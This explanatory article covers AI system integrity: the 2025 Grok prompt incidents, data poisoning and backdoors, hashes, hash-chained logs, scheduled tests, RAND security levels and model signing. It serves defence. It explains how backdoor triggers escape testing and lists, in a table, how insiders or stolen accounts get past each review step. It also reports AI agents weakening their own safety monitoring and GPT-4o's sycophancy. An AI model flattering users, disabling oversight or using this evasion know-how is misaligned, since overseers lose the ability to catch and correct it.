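# Protecting AI Systems Against Tampering and Unauthorised Change

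## What tampering with an AI system means

Tampering with an AI system means changing its model, data or instructions without permission from the organisation responsible for it. A system keeps its integrity as long as nobody has made such a change. Much of the subject comes from ordinary software security, but AI adds a difficulty because nobody can read a trained model the way a programmer reads code. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers learned in training that determine what it does. A large model has many billions of them. During inference, when a trained model is run to produce outputs, it also reads text from outside its weights, beginning with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation.

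### The Grok incidents of 2025

Three public cases concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. (The company has since changed its name; SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) give it as SpaceXAI LLC.)

In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI had made public. It told the chatbot to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) that, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee had added the line believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed it once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that the open prompts had worked as they should. Nolan describes the block as brief but gives no start date. *xAI alters Grok chatbot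 to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), published by The Decoder, dates both the users' reports and xAI's confirmation to 23 February.

The May change was harder to miss. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users who asked Grok about HBO's name changes or a baseball player's salary got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern first, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and CNBC reproduced it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that it went on for several hours. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed, someone bypassed the company's review process and altered the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI restored the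 old prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person, and VentureBeat noted that it did not explain exactly what had changed or how the change had got through.

In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a bad update. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code change at about 11 p.m. on 7 July restored deprecated instructions, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI said it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but in its first public message, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), it credited users with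 helping to identify the problem. Engineers then removed and varied lines of the instructions to find which ones caused the replies. They settled on a few, including one telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and one telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

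All of these explanations come from xAI. Outsiders could confirm what Grok wrote and, in February, what its prompt contained, but not who made a change or why. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the "politically correct" line xAI blamed in July did not appear in the prompt history the company had been publishing since May. Later in July, a bipartisan group of US legislators asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

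### What can be altered

Even a complete record of Grok's prompts would have covered only one part of the system. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder infers that xAI had other ways to steer the answers, such as further training. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a practical rule for drawing the system's boundary: anything that can change the output belongs in the inventory.

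| Part | Who could change it | What a user would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data suppliers, the developer's staff, and anyone who can edit a web page that the developer collects | Usually nothing, until a certain subject or phrase comes up |
| Weights | Staff or intruders who can write to the store of model files; anyone who republishes a downloadable model | Anything from no difference to a different character under the same name |
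| System prompt | The operator's staff, or an intruder with their access | A sudden shift across unrelated conversations, as in May 2025 |
| Retrieval sources (documents the system looks up while answering) | Whoever can edit the documents or their index, including strangers if the system searches the web | Wrong answers on the topics those documents cover, often with a citation |
| Serving software | The provider's engineers, its cloud host, and the authors of the code libraries it uses | Stray characters, forgetfulness or weaker answers, often for only some users |
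| Hardware | Makers of chips and their built-in software; data-centre staff | Usually nothing, perhaps rare errors on particular machines |

The system prompt is the easiest of these to alter. It is a few paragraphs of text, a change takes effect at once, and an operator can undo it within minutes. Changes to training data take effect more slowly and are much harder to reverse, because training spreads their influence through the weights. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what the trained model does. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it. The word, phrase or situation that activates a backdoor is its trigger. An attacker can also install a backdoor directly by replacing the approved model file with an altered copy.

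ISACA's inventory includes the sets of test questions that an organisation uses to evaluate its models. Users never see these questions, but someone who can edit them can make an altered model appear to pass.

### Three separate questions

Organisations can detect changes to a file with a hash, a short value computed from the file. If any bit of the file changes, so does the hash. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character value for a file of any size. An organisation computes the hash when it approves a model, keeps the value somewhere safe, and computes it again before loading the file to check that the two values match. A digital signature ties the hash to an approver, who signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key approved that exact hash.

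Both tools help check whether a system is the approved one. Neither tests what the model does, so they can't show whether the approved system was sound in the first place or whether it is behaving as intended now. Suppose, for example, that a clinic approves a model that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine, and records the model's hash.

- Before the approval, a data supplier had poisoned the training data so that any message naming a certain drug counts as routine. The hash matches. No patient has mentioned the drug yet, so the model is also sorting every message correctly. It was never sound.
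- The approved model was sound, but a technician has replaced it, without asking, with a newer version that sorts equally well. Patients get the service the clinic intended, from a system that nobody approved.
- The file is intact and the model is sound, but a server fault cuts off the last lines of long messages before the model reads them. Urgent cases go into the wrong queue.

Answering yes to one of the questions therefore doesn't settle the other two. Real systems fail in the same ways. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool Claude Code to make answers shorter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, and scores fell by 3% on one of them. It withdrew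 the line four days after shipping it. Claude Code had been running the approved prompt, but Anthropic had been wrong to approve it.

The first question also depends on what the hash covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it performs much like that model on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. A hash of the weights would be the same for both products. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory and cost, creates the opposite problem. A quantised copy gives nearly the same answers as the original but has a completely different hash.

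xAI's account of July 2025 is awkward to place. The company called the May change unauthorised but did not say so of the July one, which it described as an update of its own. If approval attaches to the update, Grok was running the approved system that day. If it attaches to the instructions the model finally received, it probably was not, since xAI said those instructions had come in unexpectedly. A company has to decide which of these it is approving before it can check anything.

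### Faults, undisclosed changes and adversarial inputs

Tampering does not require malice. The employee in the February case meant to help, according to xAI, but the change was still unauthorised. The lack of authorisation distinguishes tampering from several other things that can look identical to a user.

An accidental fault can look like tampering. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change in how the servers shared their load, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Anthropic's regular tests missed the damage,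 partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and Anthropic investigated only after weeks of complaints. An intruder in the serving software could have produced the same symptoms, so investigators need records of who changed what and when to tell an accident from tampering.

A provider can also change a system with full internal authority but without telling its users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it had deliberately weakened the model's help with building frontier language models and did not notify users. The original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved, listed the methods as rewriting the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic had disclosed this only in a paragraph of a 319-page document, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reported in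 *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Anthropic made the limits visible a day after the release, following an outcry.

One argument for such secrecy is that a visible refusal gives attackers a signal they can use to search for a way round it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point but objects that honest users lose the same signal. They cannot report a wrongly flagged request if they never learn of the flag, and the limits could widen without anyone outside noticing. Fable 5's integrity was intact under the definition used here, because its developer approved the change. But customers were not using the system they thought they were, and comparing it with Anthropic's approved version would not have revealed the difference.

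Adversarial inputs, by contrast, are designed to make a model err or disobey its operator without altering the system, so its hashes would still match. A common form is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok gave this explanation, but a chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence. Three days earlier, IBTimes UK had reported that users were exploiting profile bios on X to make Grok post offensive messages.

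The label "adversarial prompting" can also serve as an excuse. Musk used it in November 2025 to explain why Grok had begun praising him extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that he did not explain how seemingly straightforward questions could count as adversarial. An altered prompt can make hostile inputs more effective. In July 2025, the revived instructions led Grok to echo whatever extremist posts it was answering.

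### Access and error rates

How much an investigator can learn depends first on their access to the model. The X users who caught the May change had black-box access, meaning they could only query the model and read its replies. White-box access lets an investigator inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. For most commercial models, only the developer has white-box access. Customers use an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a named model.

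Any test for tampering will flag some unaltered systems and miss some altered ones. Its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered systems it flags, and its power is the share of altered systems it flags. The proportion of alarms that are false depends on both rates and on how rare tampering is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems are altered, and a test has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 90%. It will flag about 9 of the altered systems and about 10 of the 990 unaltered ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

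A test's power to detect a change falls quickly when the change affects only some requests. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing bug, a customer who sent 100 separate requests, each equally likely to be misrouted, would have had about a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. The customer would still have had to notice one slightly worse answer among a hundred.

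## Approving, recording and monitoring changes

Customers can only watch a model's answers, but the organisation that runs the model can also decide in advance who may change it, record every change, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. Software companies have long worked this way. However, reviewers cannot read a model's weights as they would read code, so they base approval of a new model on records of how the developer trained it and on its test results.

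### One change, from request to reversal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the change from start to finish.

The update began as several proposals, including better use of customers' feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. OpenAI tests such changes separately and then combines them into one model. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting flattery. Somebody therefore had to be responsible for the combination as well as for each proposal.

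Before a launch, OpenAI's experts spend time talking with the new model. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in a trial liked the new version. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched it and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block launches over doubts about a model's behaviour, even when the metrics look good, and to let volunteers try some updates before release.

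OpenAI had authorised this update, so it was a bad change rather than tampering. A malicious change would have to pass the same steps, and each step has a weakness that an employee, or someone using an employee's stolen account, can exploit.

| Step | Failure it catches | How an insider or stolen account gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | A change that nobody will answer for | The thief files the request from the owner's account |
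| Second reviewer | One person's mistake, or one person acting alone | An accomplice, a second stolen account, or a reviewer who approves without reading |
| Test results | Any loss of quality or safety that the tests measure | Editing the test questions, or testing one file and releasing another |
| Staged release | Faults that appear only in real use, while few people are exposed | A backdoor whose trigger no early user types |
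| Live monitoring | Faults that develop or come to light after release | Switching off alerts, or making the bad behaviour too rare to notice |
| Reversal | Harm that would otherwise continue | Altering or deleting the stored old version |

Emergency fixes need care. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit was a sensible response, but any route that lets staff change a live system quickly is also attractive to an intruder. A company can keep such a route but require a second person's approval at the time and a full review the next day. Restoring an old version can also do damage if that version was faulty, as when an update revived Grok's deprecated instructions in July 2025.

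### Insiders and stolen accounts

Someone who steals an account gets all of its owner's permissions, so a company's systems will treat the thief and the owner alike. Requiring a second person's approval helps against both thieves and owners who misuse their access. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that several people authorise every deployment, and that someone independent then check that the deployed model matches the approved one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, goes further by requiring two people to approve any operation on the weights, at least one of whom must hold the company's highest internal clearance. It suggests enforcing this cryptographically, for example by splitting a secret between two people so that neither can act alone. Changing who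 is paired with whom makes collusion harder.

Senior executives are harder to guard against because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review them. For example, a two-person rule gives little protection against a chief executive who can suspend it. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that many of the measures they list slow down ordinary work, which discourages companies from adopting them.

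Two approvals also do not guarantee that two people have read a change carefully. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its programming tool Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A mistake in the code made the tool keep discarding reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. The mistake got past several human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the symptoms, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, even though nobody had tried to hide it. When the company later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with the related code for context, the newer model Claude Opus 4.7 found the mistake but its predecessor did not.

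AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also make changes that nobody approved. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent's changes need the same approval and record as an employee's.

### Logs that reveal editing

Banerjee and Aarne want a deployment log to state who approved a model, what tests it went through and how it should behave. An insider who has made an improper change has an obvious reason to edit that log afterwards. Chaining the entries together with hashes makes such editing visible:

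h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, entry_i is the text of the i-th entry, and h_(i-1) is the value stored with the entry before it. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. Each stored value therefore depends on its own entry and on every earlier one.

A log might have four entries: Chen requests version 8 of a model, Okafor approves it, it goes to 5% of users, and then it goes to everyone. If Chen later replaces Okafor's name in the second entry, anyone who recomputes h_2 gets a value that differs from the stored one. If Chen overwrites h_2 with the new value, h_3 no longer matches, because it depends on the old h_2. Correcting h_3 then causes a mismatch at h_4. To hide the same change in a log of a million entries, Chen would have to replace every value from h_2 onward.

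The chain's formula contains no secret, so an attacker who can write to the whole log can recompute a million values in seconds and leave a false but consistent history. The chain therefore exposes tampering by someone who can alter only part of the log, but not by an administrator with full control of it.

The remedy is to give the latest value to another party as the log grows. An auditor who received h_4 on the day of the full release holds only 64 characters, but they are enough to reveal a change to any of the four entries. Chen cannot produce a different history that ends in the same h_4, since finding one would take about 2^256 attempts, and she cannot delete the last entry undetected. She can still rewrite entries added since the last deposit, so hourly deposits leave up to an hour of entries unprotected.

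The party holding the values should be one that the log's administrators cannot instruct or dismiss. A value alone can show that someone edited the log but not what it originally contained, which is a reason for that party to keep full copies too. If several outside parties hold this material, they should compare what they have received, because a dishonest company could give each a different history. Companies can also store logs on write-once media, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest for training data.

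A hash chain protects log entries only after someone has written them. It doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when written, and it stays intact if an intruder replaces the model without making an entry. To detect a missing entry, the operator has to compare the log with the system itself. Banerjee and Aarne propose regular checks that the model in service still has the approved hash. RAND, a US research organisation, includes similar checks in its list of controls for deployed weights, along with a central inventory of models and secure backups.

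The comparison is much harder during training, when the weights change at every step and no approved hash exists yet. A company could save a copy at each step, but saving a one-terabyte model at 100,000 steps would take 100,000 terabytes, plus the data and settings needed to check each step. Banerjee and Aarne consider this storage problem unsolved.

### Running the same tests on a schedule

Hash checks do not measure behaviour, and complaints arrive late, so a provider can also send a set of prompts to the live system every day and count the failures. The prompts have to stay the same, or a change in the count might come from them instead of the model.

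Suppose the set has 500 prompts and the approved model fails 2% of them on average, or 10 per run. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so the count will vary. The standard error, a measure of how much the rate varies by chance, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 0.63 percentage points. If one day's run has 20 failures, its failure rate is 4%, about 3.2 standard errors above the average.

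Chance alone would produce 20 or more failures in roughly 0.3% of runs, so a provider that tests daily and sets its alarm at 20 can expect about one false alarm a year. The test is less reliable at detecting a real increase in failures. If the true failure rate has doubled to 4%, a single run has only slightly better than an even chance of reaching 20, although three daily runs have about a 90% chance of setting off the alarm at least once.

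Detecting smaller changes takes far more prompts, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. The set would need about 8,000 prompts for a rise from 2% to 2.5% to stand out by the same 3.2 standard errors. All these figures assume that failures are independent and that the test prompts reach the same servers as customers' requests.

If a model passes all 3,000 test prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. A model that fails a proportion p of prompts has a (1 − p)^3000 chance of passing 3,000 in a row, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The calculation requires 3,000 separate prompts drawn from the kind of use in question, so running the same 500 prompts six times does not count.

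The result doesn't show how the model responds to an untested trigger. A model with a backdoor that responds to one invented word will pass all 3,000 prompts if none of them contains the word. Adding more ordinary prompts barely helps. If the trigger appears in one request in a million, a random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 0.3% chance of including it. Attackers can make the trigger even less likely to appear in tests. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a programming model that misbehaves only when it sees both signs of an American code base and a particular company's name, so that it stays harmless during the developer's own tests.

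Someone who knows the questions can also train an altered model to answer them correctly. A provider can guard against this by keeping some of the questions secret from the people who build and deploy the model.

### Anthropic's serving bugs

Three bugs in Anthropic's serving software degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, although Anthropic was already running regular tests and releasing changes to small groups first. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as its own, so one change can have different effects in different places.

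The routing error began on 5 August, affecting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, and peaked at 16% two days after the load-balancing change of 29 August. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The share of people who noticed was higher. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too.

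On 25 August, a wrong setting on Anthropic's Google-designed chips introduced the bug that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The bug affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by this bug or by the remaining one, which was the hardest to find.

To choose the next word, Claude ranks the candidates by probability and picks at random from the top of the list. The model is too large for one chip, so several chips have to produce a consistent ranking. Some parts of the calculation ran at higher numerical precision than others, so the most probable word sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had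 also hidden a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the top candidates quickly. For some combinations of model and workload, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on what had run just before and whether debugging tools were switched on.

The tests missed the bugs partly because they were too noisy. If a 500-prompt set like the one above had been running in early August, the routing error would have raised its failure rate from 2% to only 2.8%, even if every misrouted prompt had failed. That increase is about 1.25 standard errors, which is within ordinary daily variation. Anthropic gives other reasons too. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29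 August, nobody connected them with that day's routine load-balancing change.

Better records could have helped with the last of these, since a log of changes is most useful when staff can compare it with a graph of complaints. Records might also have helped with the workaround if they had shown the engineers who removed it everything it was doing. It is uncertain whether they could have, because the people who wrote the workaround did not know everything it did either.

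Anthropic corrected the routing on its own servers from 4 September and rolled back the other two changes between 2 and 12 September. It replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of speed, and added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. After the Claude Code problems of 2026, Anthropic began requiring every change to that product's system prompt to go through a broad set of tests for each model. It also promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version instead of one built for trying out new features.

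### Approving updates in advance

Reviewing every new version from scratch is slow, especially when a regulator does it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get permission for future updates when they apply to sell the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides into three parts. A description lists the specific changes planned. A protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, including the scores a new version must reach. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The current edition (2025) keeps the same structure.

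For example, the maker of software that looks for fractures in X-rays of adults might plan to retrain it each year on images from new models of scanner. The protocol might require every new version to find at least 92% of the fractures in a set of test images from several hospitals, none of them used in training. The maker could release a new version without a new application only if that version met this threshold and the plan's other conditions. Extending the software to children would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new application.

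Breaking the plan has legal consequences, although the guidance is not binding. FDA warns that a device changed in breach of its plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines and allows the agency to seek its seizure or a court order. A maker does not breach the plan by dropping a planned change or applying separately for it. FDA also recommends that makers use the label to tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may alter how it performs.

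Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, FDA prevents gradual drift by comparing the new device with the version that existed before any updates under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

Under such a plan, the regulator approves a procedure and a range of outcomes instead of a single file. Each update will have a new hash, so an inspector checking whether it is authorised needs a record linking that hash to the plan and the test results. The FDA also relies on the maker to report those results truthfully, since it does not review each planned update before release. A plan includes only the tests the maker thought of, so OpenAI could have written one for GPT-4o in early 2025 without setting any limit on flattery.

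### RAND's security levels

How much protection a company needs depends on who might attack it. Drawing on interviews with security and AI experts, RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for model weights, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels concern theft, but some of the measures also make the weights harder to alter.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that also help against alteration |
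|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | A log of every sensitive operation; weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; frequent comparison of systems with a trusted reference copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware protection for monitoring logs; only listed software may run |
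| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

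RAND stated that it was considering only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and that protecting a model's integrity was important but outside its scope. A thief has to move terabytes out of the building, so SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave. That limit does not stop an employee from adding one line to a system prompt, or a stranger from planting a poisoned page on a website that the developer will later collect. A company could therefore meet a high security level while its AI systems remain easy to tamper with.

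RAND's later work only partly fills this gap. *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that altered weights can lead to poorer performance or targeted attacks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to research know-how, but it again deals with unauthorised disclosure. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent set of levels for integrity.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest, though only for the top level. It covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Weights would be kept in enclosed parts of an isolated network, where only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature could run. Outside those enclosures, researchers and AI models could run experimental code on restricted machines without full human review. All data from outside would be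 held in a separate area for screening, and people would examine anything flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. They also count misaligned AI models as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to them to a later version.

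## Signing models and datasets

A company can check its models against its own list of approved hashes, but someone who downloads a model from a website has no such list. A hash posted next to the file is little help, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature is harder to fake, because producing one requires the developer's secret key.

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes several models from 2023 and early 2024 that users downloaded in good faith from model-sharing sites and that contained code to steal data or give attackers access to their computers. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that freely downloadable models carry serious supply-chain risks. An attacker can replace a model with malware, or a developer can train a model with a vulnerable version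 of a software framework or on poisoned or restricted data. The paper proposes that publishers sign their models and prove facts about the datasets they used. Signing protects against replacement, but the problems with frameworks and data arise before a model is signed, so addressing them requires records of how the developer made the model.

### From a folder of files to a signed model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format itself. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

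1. The developer's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, leaving the model's own files untouched.
4. If the developer uses the public signing service Sigstore, the signature also goes into a public log.
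5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. Every file it is about to use has to match.

A single signature covers the whole manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, explains why in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). If developers signed each file separately, users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and could end up with files from different versions. An attacker could, for instance, combine new weights with an old tokeniser, and each file would still pass its signature check.

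Keeping a separate hash for each file also saves time. A processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second would need more than half an hour for a one-terabyte model. Sixteen cores could split the files between them and finish in about two minutes, if the disks could read the data fast enough. If a site offers a model in several formats, a user who needs only one can check just the files for that format.

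An insider can swap a model after training ends and before the company publishes it, and a signature made at publication would then cover the swapped version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training produces the files, and again at publication. Users should check a model when they download it and again just before loading it, although neither check reveals a change made in memory afterwards. Anyone who quantises or further trains a model produces new files, which need a new signature.

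### A new key for every signature

A developer who signs with the same secret key for years has to guard it all that time, because a thief who copies it can sign anything in the developer's name. Managing keys is also tedious. Chaudhuri and colleagues think this is probably why few developers in early 2024 were using the older signing method offered by Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

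Sigstore avoids the need to store a secret key by using a new one for each signature. The developer, or the automated system that trains the model, first logs in through an identity provider, which issues a token confirming the account. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore with the token. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate linking the public key to that account. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. After signing, the program can discard the secret key so that it can't be stolen later.

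The certificate has usually expired by the time a user checks the model. The user can still verify the signature, because the public log shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

The log also lets a company see what others have signed in its name. An insider with access to the right account can still sign as the company, but cannot quietly remove the resulting entry. To detect the misuse, someone at the company has to compare the entries with its actual releases. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* slightly overstates this protection when it says that monitoring the log means a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them. An internal log with chained hashes offers similar protection against rewriting, but outsiders usually cannot read it.

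Developers can use OMS without the public log by signing with ordinary long-lived keys, company certificates or a private copy of Sigstore. A company working on an unannounced model might prefer one of these, since a public entry shows which account signed something and when, but it then loses the outside scrutiny that the public log allows.

### One changed byte and one stolen account

Suppose a hospital downloads a language model that a lab has published as a settings file, a tokeniser file and two weight files. An attacker has changed one byte in the second weight file, which changes that file's hash entirely. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins with 185f8db3. The hospital's program recomputes the four hashes, finds that one does not match, and refuses to load the model. The mismatch shows which file changed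 but not what the change would have done.

The attacker has other options, and some of them work.

| What the attacker does | Result of the hospital's check |
|---|---|
| Changes a byte in a weight file | Fails, because the hash does not match the manifest |
| Changes the byte and corrects the hash in the manifest | Fails, because the signature does not fit the new manifest |
| Signs the new manifest from the attacker's own account | Fails if the hospital insists on the lab's identity; passes if it accepts any valid signature |
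| Removes the signature | Fails only if the hospital refuses unsigned models |
| Supplies an old model that the lab signed before finding a fault in it | Passes, unless the hospital also checks the version |
| Takes over the lab's authorised account and signs a malicious model | Passes |

Anyone with an account can get a valid signature from Sigstore, so a signature is of little use unless the user knows whose it should be. The OMS software therefore takes the expected identity as an input when it checks a Sigstore signature. Signing protects users from a malicious distributor altering a model only if they check the signature, know which identity to expect and refuse unsigned models, so CoSAI overstates the protection when it writes that signing completely eliminates this risk.

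Files signed with the stolen account pass every part of the check because the hashes match, the signature fits the manifest, and the certificate names the right account. The lab may discover the theft from the unexpected entry in the public log, but the signature stays mathematically valid, so the lab has to warn the hospital separately or publish a list of signatures that users should no longer accept.

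### Recording how a developer made a model

A signature on a manifest identifies who approved a set of files. A provenance record also describes how the files were made. In CoSAI's general form, identity A states that process P produced model X using inputs I, and signs the statement so that nobody else can alter it unnoticed.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for software developers, sets levels for how far users can trust the record of a build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. At Build Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of their reach. Otherwise, malicious code inside a build could get a genuine signature on a bad program.

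Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that a bill of materials lists what is in a piece of software, while signed provenance also records how the developer made it. A bill of materials for an AI model would list its datasets, its training software and any parent model it was built from. Suppose researchers find poisoned records in a public dataset. A company with a bill for each of its 40 models could search for the dataset's hash and find that six models were trained on it directly and two more had one of those six as a parent. Without the bills, staff would have to rely on memory and old project files.

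Whoever writes the bill could still leave out a dataset, by mistake or on purpose. CoSAI accepts this and leaves users to decide which signers they trust, and to stop trusting those who make false statements. With ordinary software, an independent party can sometimes run a stronger check by repeating a build from the same source code and comparing the results. This is rarely practical with a large model, because retraining could cost millions of dollars and small differences in how the chips carry out the arithmetic usually produce slightly different weights.

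### Datasets that keep changing

A developer can sign a finished model once because its files are fixed, but a training dataset goes through many versions before anyone uses it. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe developers removing duplicates, filling gaps from other sources, changing formats, adding labels and generating artificial examples. Each step produces a dataset with different hashes. A signature on the original collection therefore does not cover the version the model was trained on, unless a record of every step between them, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call lineage, links the two.

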